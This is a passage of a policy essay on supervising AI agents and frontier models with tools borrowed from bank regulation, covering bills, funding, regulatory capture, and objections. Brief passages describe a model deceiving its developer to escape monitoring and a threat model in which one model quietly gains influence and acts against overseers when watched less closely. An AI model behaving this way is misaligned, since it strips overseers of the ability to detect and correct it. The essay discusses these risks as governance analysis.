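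All three bills mainly supervise single models. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defined a critical safety incident as the theft of or tampering with a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. In the invented stress test, the hospitals' agents emptied the distributors' warehouses, but nobody stole or lost control of a model and no agent deceived anyone. A regulator using this definition would probably have received no report.

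A shortage of technical staff could be another problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the July version did little to set up the office that would carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found a related weakness in a framework that would require CAISI to test models before release. Developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on whether CAISI had enough people and equipment to finish on time. For example, if a test takes two people four weeks, six testers can handle three models a month, and a fourth could be released untested.

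### Proposals that look beyond single models

Of these designs, only Mehta's proposed clearing house for reports is built to find patterns across laboratories. It would include government and outside experts, so it does well on both information and expertise. It couldn't give orders as a voluntary pilot, but Mehta hopes a later law will build on it.

Another approach is to let private regulators compete. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in 2023 that governments license these regulators, set the outcomes they must achieve and audit the results. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a voluntary version, in which a developer that met a private body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The private body would supervise the whole company, including models the company uses only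 internally. The government could authorise several bodies with different methods.

Competition among private regulators might produce better tests, and a regulator that pays market salaries could hire good engineers. Competition might also reward the most lenient regulator, and Ball includes safeguards against this. For an ecosystem, the larger problem is that competition divides information among regulators. If the same jailbreak works at two laboratories with different regulators, each regulator sees one ordinary failure. Mehta proposes that the private regulators send their reports to a central coordinator. Ball also sees a need for an intermediary, because developers who share safety information directly may break competition law.

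In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed an international Geotechnology Stability Board. Like the Financial Stability Board (FSB), it would bring together national regulators and standard-setting bodies, which would pool their expertise to prevent AI crises or stop them from spreading. It would therefore deal with interactions, including those between countries, but could not give companies orders.

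| Proposal | Mainly supervises | Sight across firms | Source of expertise | Power over many firms at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Single models | Test results from each developer | Experts paid by industry | Could coordinate a slowdown |
| Treasury-backed plan | Single models | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| FRONTIER Act | Single models | Incident reports | Private verifiers | Blocks models case by case |
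| MONITOR Act | Single models | Applications for approval | Private verifiers | Approves models case by case |
| SAFE AI Act | Single models and the pace of development | Evaluators inside each company | Government | Limits on growth in abilities |
| Mehta's clearing house | Patterns across laboratories | Reports from those that take part | Government and outside experts | None while voluntary |
| Private regulators | Single developers | Divided among regulators | Private regulators | None |
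| Geotechnology Stability Board | Crises that spread | What governments share | Governments and companies | None |

Even Mehta's coordinator would watch laboratories rather than the hospitals, banks and brokers that run most agents. None of the eight would clearly have both a map of dependencies across the economy and the power to act on it.

### What international bodies have asked for

Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors in August 2026 about the most advanced AI models. According to *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), published with the letter on 31 August, he asked governments to support safe and responsible release and deployment of models "as a priority". He also said that financial firms should be able to recover from disruption, and that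 the technology companies and other services they share should be resilient.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes the letter's warning that cyberattacks, the immediate worry, could undermine confidence across the system, especially because outside providers are "highly concentrated". That is a macroprudential argument. FSB members can tell banks to prepare for a provider's failure, but most of them have no say over when a developer releases a model. The FSB is considering what it can do within its mandate. In 2025, it had already decided to put less effort into new policy and more into checking that members carry out what they have agreed, according to the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2025).

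In September 2026, the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack, but governments can share only what they know. OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in Australia about the Medicare breach. If the agent had broken into a Chinese system instead, the channel might have gone unused for just as long.

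Britain wants a broader agreement, called the Manchester Compact, during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Disclosure could include the dependencies that countries share, if the negotiators ask for it. A common format for incident reports would be a modest but useful start, since officials in two countries can't tell that they have the same problem if they describe it differently.

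Mehta thinks a single global regulator is unnecessary, citing the Basel Committee, which sets standards that national supervisors apply. Agreement between the United States, the EU and one other large jurisdiction would cover much of the field, but an American industry body may struggle to secure it. Nguyen and colleagues expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept such a body as the judge of international standards, and would reserve seats on it for those governments.

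### One new body or many sector regulators

Regulators of banks, hospitals and ports know their industries and already have legal powers over them. They would understand that a ten-minute delay is dangerous for an order of blood but not for office chairs. A new agency would have to learn this, and might take years to hire staff and win its first court case.

Sector regulators can each assess their own sector correctly and still miss a shortage across sectors. Suppose 35 banks, 20 hospitals and 15 port operators use model A, and all of them name provider B as their backup. Provider B can take 50 extra customers. Each regulator counts only the organisations in its own sector and concludes that provider B has enough room. If model A fails, 70 organisations turn to provider B and 20 of them are left without a backup.

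Those who want a new body for the models themselves disagree about how much of a government agency it should be. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from the day it was set up. Both designs would concentrate on developers, and neither would find the problem with provider B.

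A small central body could identify shared dependence on provider B without replacing the three sector regulators. It would collect dependency data, run exercises across sectors, and tell the regulators to limit how many of their firms rely on the provider. FSOC's experience suggests that the central body should be able to order the use of a short list of regulatory tools, as the Financial Policy Committee can, rather than only recommend it. The sector regulators would still decide how each hospital or bank complied.

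### Industry money or public money

Testing advanced models takes expensive computing and people whom AI companies also want to hire. Hassabis wants industry to pay for both. Public budgets might be too small, and it is arguably fair to charge the companies that create the risk.

Companies would be paying their own examiners, a conflict of interest that Nguyen and colleagues compare with credit ratings before 2008, when the sellers of mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA requires its public governors to outnumber its industry governors, but Nguyen and colleagues note a concern that the public governors may acquire conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues propose separating the funding by function. Only neutral sources would pay for writing the definition of "safe", companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the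 public would carry out the tests. Companies would also have to commit money and access to their models together for several years, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either.

The way companies fund their supervisor may matter more than whether they fund it. If five developers each volunteer $40 million a year, any of them can threaten to withdraw a fifth of the supervisor's budget after a bad test result. A compulsory levy of the same size removes that threat. Large American banks already pay for the Financial Stability Oversight Council and its research office through a compulsory levy.

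A similar argument concerns who does the testing. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) defended the private verifiers in an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act as "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Institute for Security and Technology replies that, with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July FRONTIER bill did address the conflict of interest by requiring the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether the verifiers were still independent.

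### Rules or discretion

A supervisor with wide discretion can respond to something nobody foresaw, but developers can't prepare to meet criteria they haven't been told. After export controls shut off Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, four members of Congress from both parties had to ask the Commerce Department for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the controls and other steps amounted to a licensing system, although an executive order issued ten days before the controls had disclaimed any intention of creating one.

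Fixed rules are predictable, but they can produce predictable errors. If a law required every laboratory to suspend its models whenever the same class of jailbreak worked on models from two laboratories, coincidence alone could trigger a suspension in most months. Developers would also know exactly how close to the limit they could go.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting or pausing a dangerous system. A reasonable version would let the supervisor decide when an emergency called for immediate action, but its order would lapse after perhaps 14 days unless it published its reasons and an outside panel or court agreed.

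### Capture by industry and misuse by the state

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. This rarely takes bribery, because companies know more than officials do, can offer them better jobs, and suggest wording at every consultation. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (October 2026), Hashim criticised a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. Companies are entitled to propose laws, but lawmakers need their own experts to assess what the wording would do.

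Mehta would make officials wait before joining a laboratory, disclose their private meetings with companies, and bring outsiders into rule-making. The coordinator would also need its own machine-learning experts to check what laboratories tell it. Nguyen and colleagues want testing to become a profession with stable careers, scholarships and conflict-of-interest rules, so that it isn't just a step towards a job at an AI company.

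The state can also misuse a supervisor. With access to every leading laboratory, a government could spy on their work under the pretext of safety, force them to build secret ways into their products, or punish a company that had fallen out of favour. Mehta adds that a later government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily under a better one. The proposed safeguards are:

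- a law that limits what officials may use the reports for, with penalties for other uses;
- reports that leave out model weights and users' data;
- an oversight board with seats for laboratories and civil society, which publishes who has looked at the data;
- a right to challenge designations and emergency decisions in court;
- an expiry date, after which the legislature must renew the supervisor's powers.

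Some safeguards against state abuse also make it easier for industry to weaken supervision. Giving laboratories seats on the supervisory body makes abuse harder to hide, but also lets them influence it. If the supervisor's powers expire unless renewed, a legislature can end an abusive regime by doing nothing, but industry can also end a good one by delaying the vote. Court review protects a company from a vindictive minister, although other firms also learned from MetLife's victory that they could resist designation. Giving laboratories only a minority of the seats would help, as would extending the supervisor's powers for a few months if a vote is late.

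Officials are harder to fool if they have in-house experts who can check a laboratory's claims, and requiring them to publish the reasons and evidence for an order makes it harder to use one as a punishment. Publication is difficult when the evidence would show attackers what to do. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding before the first such case what the public, the laboratory and people with security clearance may each see. They would also let intelligence agencies advise on the tests but not write them, and they warn that secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

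## Objections to borrowing from banking at all

Even a supervisor with good data, honest staff and well-defined powers could be the wrong institution for AI agents. Someone who accepts every design described so far could still argue that bank supervision relies on conditions AI lacks, that it hasn't worked very well even for banks, or that other industries offer better models.

### No balance sheet, market price or lender of last resort

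One objection is that bank supervision relies on three things for which AI has no equivalent: balance sheets that outsiders can audit, market prices for risk, and a central bank that can lend in an emergency. On this view, tools that depend on them won't work for AI. Mehta concedes that all three are missing but doesn't accept the conclusion.

A supervisor can check a bank's balance sheet against someone else's records. If a bank reports that a company owes it £5 million, the company's accounts should show the same debt. The totals also have to add up, because a bank that sells a bond no longer has it. An auditor of AI models has no such total to check, because a developer can copy a model and still have the original.

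Bank supervisors can check their own judgment of a bank's risk against market prices. *Intelligent financial system* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) describes finance as a way of turning scattered information into prices. One useful price is the cost of insuring a bank's debt. If insurance costs 3% a year and creditors would lose 60% of their money in a default, investors are acting as if the chance of default is about 5% a year (0.03 ÷ 0.6). Bad news changes the figure within minutes. Supervisors of AI agents have no comparable price. A developer's share price is a poor substitute because it mostly reflects expected profits, not harm to outsiders. But this disadvantage is smaller than it looks, because market prices can also miss risk. In early 2007, shortly before the financial crisis, insurance on the debt of large banks was close to the cheapest it had ever been.

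A lender of last resort is harder to do without. A central bank can create money and lend it to a sound bank that has run out of cash. If a compromised model has put faulty code into thousands of companies' systems, no authority can create clean systems in the same way. A government could reserve computing capacity and a vetted model for hospitals and payment services to use in an outage, which would restore service but leave the faulty code in place.

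In reply, Mehta proposes borrowing the function of each tool but not its form. For example, large banks have to write "living wills", which are plans for closing them down without a panic. An AI developer would write a plan for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency. To do so, the developer would have to find out who depends on the model, which doesn't require a balance sheet, market price or lender.

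The reply works for living wills, dependency maps and outage exercises, but less well for a tool that expresses risk as a ratio, because someone has to verify the ratio.

### Ratios that rest on guesses

Mehta also considers a harsher criticism, that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could look rigorous without the conditions that justify them there. A bad number can leave people worse off than no number, because they take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

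Before 2008, American banks reduced the capital they had to hold by replacing mortgages with securities made from similar loans. A bank needed $4 million of capital for $100 million of ordinary home loans, but only $1.6 million for the same amount of these securities if a rating agency had given them its top grade. The agencies' models gave little weight to a fall in house prices across the whole country. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

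Banks' own models were no safer. In June 2007 British regulators let the mortgage lender Northern Rock calculate its risk weights with its own models, which reduced the capital it had to hold. The bank announced a higher dividend in July, and in September its customers were queuing in the street to withdraw their savings.

In *The dog and the frisbee* (2012), Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England examined about 100 large banks as they stood at the end of 2006. Capital divided by total assets was better than capital divided by risk-weighted assets at separating the banks that later failed from those that survived.

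The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives an example from AI. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

Mehta responds by treating the safety metrics as measurements that pilot exercises could calibrate or prove wrong. That is reasonable as long as nobody relaxes a rule in the meantime. Northern Rock's models did harm because they were used to lower a requirement. Until a metric has a track record, a supervisor could use it only to tighten the rules.

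Simple counts are much less vulnerable to this objection because a supervisor can test them. If a map shows that 35 banks depend on model A, the supervisor can switch the model off in a drill and see how many banks stop making payments. No similar drill would show whether 588 hours of red-teaming were enough.

### Whether macroprudential policy works for banks

Macroprudential tools have a positive but modest record in finance, and researchers disagree about the details. If the tools had failed there, regulators would have little reason to try them on AI agents.

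*Effects of Macroprudential Policy* (Araujo, Patnam and colleagues, 2020) combined 6,627 results from 58 studies. Credit fell by about 0.04 standard deviations on average when regulators tightened housing rules or broad capital rules, and by 0.12 when they tightened rules in a group made up mostly of liquidity rules. The effects on house prices were weaker and less certain, and economic activity slowed in the short run.

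*House price booms and policy choices* (Fell, 2026), a study for the European Central Bank, draws on 81 studies and finds that a tightening reduces growth in housing credit by 0.037 standard deviations over a year and growth in house prices by 0.022. In a country where credit growth has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the reduction in credit growth is less than 0.2 percentage points.

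Even the figure of 0.037 may be too high. Journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and Fell found very strong signs of this bias. The 0.037 comes from one way of correcting for it, while a simpler weighted average gives 0.0005, which is practically zero.

However, the average covers tools that differ greatly in strength. Caps on loan payments relative to a borrower's income reduced credit growth by 0.32 to 0.37 standard deviations, nearly ten times the average. Capital rules do less to slow lending, but their main purpose is to help banks survive losses, which these estimates don't measure.

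Araujo and colleagues also found effects up to three times larger in studies of individual banks and firms than in studies of whole countries. Part of the gap may be statistical, but part may arise because borrowers switch to lenders the rules don't cover, as Goodhart's argument about boundaries predicts. SUERF's *Stylised facts on the effectiveness of macroprudential policy* reports that firms find ways around the rules.

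Slower credit growth matters mainly if it prevents crises. Belkhir, Ben Naceur and colleagues tested this in *Macroprudential Policies, Economic Growth and Banking Crises*, using data on 121 countries from 2000 to 2017. A one-unit rise in their index of macroprudential policy cut the probability of a banking crisis by 7.29 percentage points on average. It also lowered economic growth by 0.237 points, which makes a crisis slightly more likely, but the stabilising effect was larger.

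That estimate is hard to believe as a general rule. A typical rich country has a banking crisis in about 2.3% of years, and a probability of 2.3% can't fall by 7.29 percentage points. The estimate must mostly reflect countries and years with a much higher risk. Belkhir and colleagues did find the clearest effects in emerging markets. *International Evidence on the Impact of Macro‐Prudential Policies on Bank Systemic Risk* (2026), which covers 63 countries, found the policies more effective in advanced economies, but it measured banks' systemic risk rather than crises.

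A common problem with such studies is that governments tighten rules when they see trouble coming, so strict rules and crises can appear together even if the rules help. *The Transmission of Macroprudential Policy in the Tails* (Fernández-Gallardo, Lloyd and Manuel, 2026) deals with this by using only unexpected policy changes in advanced European economies that weren't responses to the economy. Tighter policy made very bad outcomes for national income rarer and milder. It also made very good ones rarer, while average growth hardly changed. Most of the benefit came from preventing credit booms.

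That is the best evidence for the policy, because the policy is meant to reduce disasters. It doesn't show that limits on shared AI models would also work, since a credit boom builds up over years and has no obvious counterpart among agents.

### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. It had put those deposits into long-term bonds that were safe from default but lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 the unrecognised losses were nearly as large as its capital.

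The post-2008 rules mostly didn't apply to Silicon Valley Bank. A 2018 law and the regulations that followed exempted a bank of its size from the full liquidity requirement, and its first Federal Reserve stress test wasn't due until 2024. An earlier test might not have helped, because the main scenario in 2022 assumed a deep recession with interest rates near zero. The bank also wasn't on any list of systemically important firms. Two days after it failed, the government judged the danger to the financial system serious enough to protect all its depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit.

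Credit Suisse was on the global list of systemically important banks and met its capital and liquidity requirements. At the end of 2022, its core capital was 14.1% of risk-weighted assets, and it held well over the required minimum of liquid assets. Customers still lost confidence after years of scandals and losses, and on 19 March 2023 the Swiss authorities arranged its sale to UBS, backed by emergency loans and a state guarantee.

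Most other banks kept lending, and they had more capital than in 2008. But central banks also lent freely, so it's hard to know how much the capital helped. Emergency lending gave central banks a way to stop the panic even after the list, the stress test and the ratios had all failed to reveal the problem. Worryingly, a supervisor of AI agents would have no similar tool.

### Rare crises and vague goals

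*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) is about the difficulty of using AI to supervise banks, but its reasoning raises doubts about macroprudential supervision by anyone. A macroprudential supervisor has very few crises to learn from and a goal, such as "ensure financial stability", that gives little practical guidance, whereas a microprudential supervisor has plenty of data and fairly stable rules, and most of its mistakes do little harm.

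In a database of past financial crises, countries had a crisis in one year out of 43. At that rate, a country would need 860 years to collect 20 examples. Because crises are so rare, even a fairly accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms. A system that detects 90% of crises and goes off wrongly in 10% of ordinary years would average 0.9 correct alarms and 4.2 false ones over 43 years, so about five in six alarms would be false.

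Each crisis also differs from the last in the details that regulators must write rules about. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that in 2008 nobody could see the whole market for mortgage securities, and that regulators learned only afterwards which data mattered. In *AI and financial stability*, Danielsson (2025) adds that nobody knows which crises the authorities have prevented, so they can learn little even from their successes.

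Nier (2025), in *Macroprudential Policy*, offers the narrower goal of reducing how much the financial system amplifies shocks. This is easier to apply to agents than "stability". In the hospital simulation, the false notice did no harm when each agent ran alone, but half the hospitals ran out of fluid when all the agents ran together. The supervisor's job would be to reduce that difference.

The rarity of crises is also less of a problem for AI in one respect, because cloud services and models have outages every year and a supervisor can repeat a simulated failure as often as it likes. But many small outages may be a poor guide to a large one, and simulations leave out whatever their designers didn't think of. Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust an index meant to predict the next AI crisis. It is a weaker reason to reject backups or limits on shared dependence,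 which can help whatever the cause.

### One dangerous system, or a deliberate attacker

Many people who worry about AI mainly fear that one very capable system will escape control, or that someone will use it as a weapon. If that is the gravest danger, a supervisor that studies the links between ordinary agents is focused on the wrong risk.

Mehta describes a case in which a single model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, quietly gains abilities and influence, and acts against its overseers when they watch it less closely. The proposed defences are a robustness score for the model and an independent group to receive early warnings. Both would be useful, but they are essentially microprudential, because they are ways to test and watch one model. Someone who thinks this danger is close has good reason to spend first on testing and containing individual models.

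Probability estimates lose much of their value when an attacker chooses when to strike, but three of Nagaraj and Lee's conclusions don't depend on such estimates: a widely shared model attracts attackers, firms spend too little on protecting one another, and removing a dangerous permission is more reliable than watching for its misuse.

An attack on a model is more profitable when more agents share that model. Suppose an attack costs £1 million to develop and steals £200 from each agent it reaches. If 10,000 agents use one model, the attacker steals £2 million and makes a £1 million profit. If the agents are spread equally over three models, an attack on any one of them steals about £670,000, which doesn't cover the cost. A limit on shared dependence could spread agents across models in this way, which no single firm could do alone.

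The protection has two gaps. If the same attack works on all three models, the attacker takes £2 million again. And a government or terrorist group that wants to cause damage may not care about profit. A macroprudential supervisor could still reduce the number of systems such an attacker reaches, but it couldn't remove the motive.

### How other industries deal with a shared fault

Aviation, like banking, has shared faults. In 2018, one such fault caused a Boeing 737 MAX to crash in Indonesia, when flight-control software reacted to a faulty sensor. Aviation investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and the regulator can order every operator of an aircraft type to act at once. Nine days after the crash, the American regulator told pilots how to respond to the fault. Authorities around the world grounded the type only after a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, bringing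 the total deaths to 346.

Aviation's method would work well for AI after a first failure, if the regulator knew who used the model. But grounding an AI model may be harder than grounding an aircraft, because airlines had other planes to use. Danielsson warns that shutting down an AI system that other systems depend on may cause more disruption than leaving it on.

Cybersecurity has had similar emergencies. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component inside a huge number of programs. The American cybersecurity agency gave federal agencies six days to deal with it, but many organisations lacked a dependency map showing which of their programs contained it.

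Rules for critical infrastructure cover more than a bank supervisor would examine. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing* that AI increasingly helps to run power, transport and communications, and itself needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A power cut could therefore stop the data centre whose software helps to restore the power. A map of only models and software would leave out that loop.

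Public health officials are good at recognising when scattered cases share a cause. Since 1996, the American network PulseNet has compared the genetic fingerprints of bacteria from patients in different states. Five food poisoning cases in five states look unrelated until the fingerprints match, and investigators can then look for a food that all five patients ate. A laboratory could compare failed agents' logs in much the same way, but a faulty prompt has no genetic fingerprint, so someone would have to decide what counts as a match.

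Suppose a fault in model A stops payments at 35 banks, as in the earlier example. Each approach would handle it differently:

| Approach | What it would do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Find the cause and order every user to fix it | The first failure, which may hit all 35 banks at once |
| Cyber and infrastructure rules | Require a patch, quick reporting and a recovery plan | A backup that relies on the same model, unless someone maps it |
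| Public health surveillance | Match the failures and trace them to model A | Any power to make the banks change |
| Liability law | Make whoever is at fault pay compensation | Losses larger than that company can pay |
| Macroprudential supervision | Limit how many banks depend on model A beforehand | Faults that no map or exercise has revealed |

Aviation is a better guide than banking to investigation, and public health is a better guide to detection. A supervisor of agents could borrow from both. But banking's main contribution is the idea of limiting in advance how many organisations share a dependency, which none of the other four approaches normally does before something has gone wrong.

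### Resilience as an alternative

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace determined by how quickly people and organisations change. They want many kinds of defence and call resilience the most neglected. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, by Kapoor and Narayanan, defines resilience as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

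Kapoor and Narayanan base their approach on the response to computer worms. Companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and released patches faster, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan would screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI. They think trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, and freely available models are only months behind the best.

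On one view, a government intervention is more extraordinary, and so needs stronger justification, if it acts on harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't directly responsible, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A legislature could set up a register of dependencies with little concern under this test. A cap on the number of banks that may use a particular model is harder to defend, because it anticipates harm and restricts a developer that may have done nothing wrong. An emergency order to shut a model down could meet all three conditions.

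Much of macroprudential policy, including spare capacity, backups and outage exercises, is also resilience policy. The two approaches differ more over compulsory gateways and limits on developers. Kapoor and Narayanan make a good case for spreading defences widely, but spreading them doesn't make them independent. If every school, hospital and power company bought its AI security checks from the same provider, each would be better protected against ordinary attacks, but all would be exposed to any attack the provider missed. Someone would still have to look for weaknesses shared across the whole group.

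They also explain why governments have done so little to build resilience. It requires many agencies and organisations to cooperate, which the American federal government is bad at, while restricting a few AI companies takes only an order from the executive. A macroprudential supervisor would have the same problem, because it couldn't do much without other regulators' help.

### Whether it is too early

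Rules written now may suit an ecosystem that soon disappears. Companies launched at least six payment and shopping protocols for agents between April 2025 and January 2026, and most may not survive. Few agents in finance act with broad autonomy. A detailed rulebook could become useless, or could keep a poor protocol in use because firms had already paid to comply with the rules.

Pendleton and colleagues argue for acting early, at least in critical infrastructure, because waiting is also hard to reverse. American utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to gradually replace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in or go back to the old way of working.

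Which side is right depends partly on how fast the cost of a fix rises. Suppose a backup for a shared service costs £20 million to build now and £60 million in two years, when more software depends on the service. Waiting saves money on average only if the chance that the service will still matter is below one in three. This calculation excludes the harm from any failure in the meantime, which would favour acting sooner.

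Nobody knows that chance yet, so the best first steps are ones that help estimate it and are easy to stop. Mehta's pilot exercises would simulate a theft from a laboratory or a jump in abilities at several laboratories. They would measure how long people took to assess the problem, how long the intruder stayed inside and how many laboratories adopted the fix. Mehta would also revise the reporting format at least once a year.

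Collecting data is not completely reversible, because deleting a dependency map doesn't recover a stolen copy or undo a government's misuse of it. These risks are a reason to start by collecting only a little detail about a few essential services. Mistakenly sending every agent's payments through one gateway would still be much worse, because thousands of firms would have built their software around it before anyone noticed the mistake.
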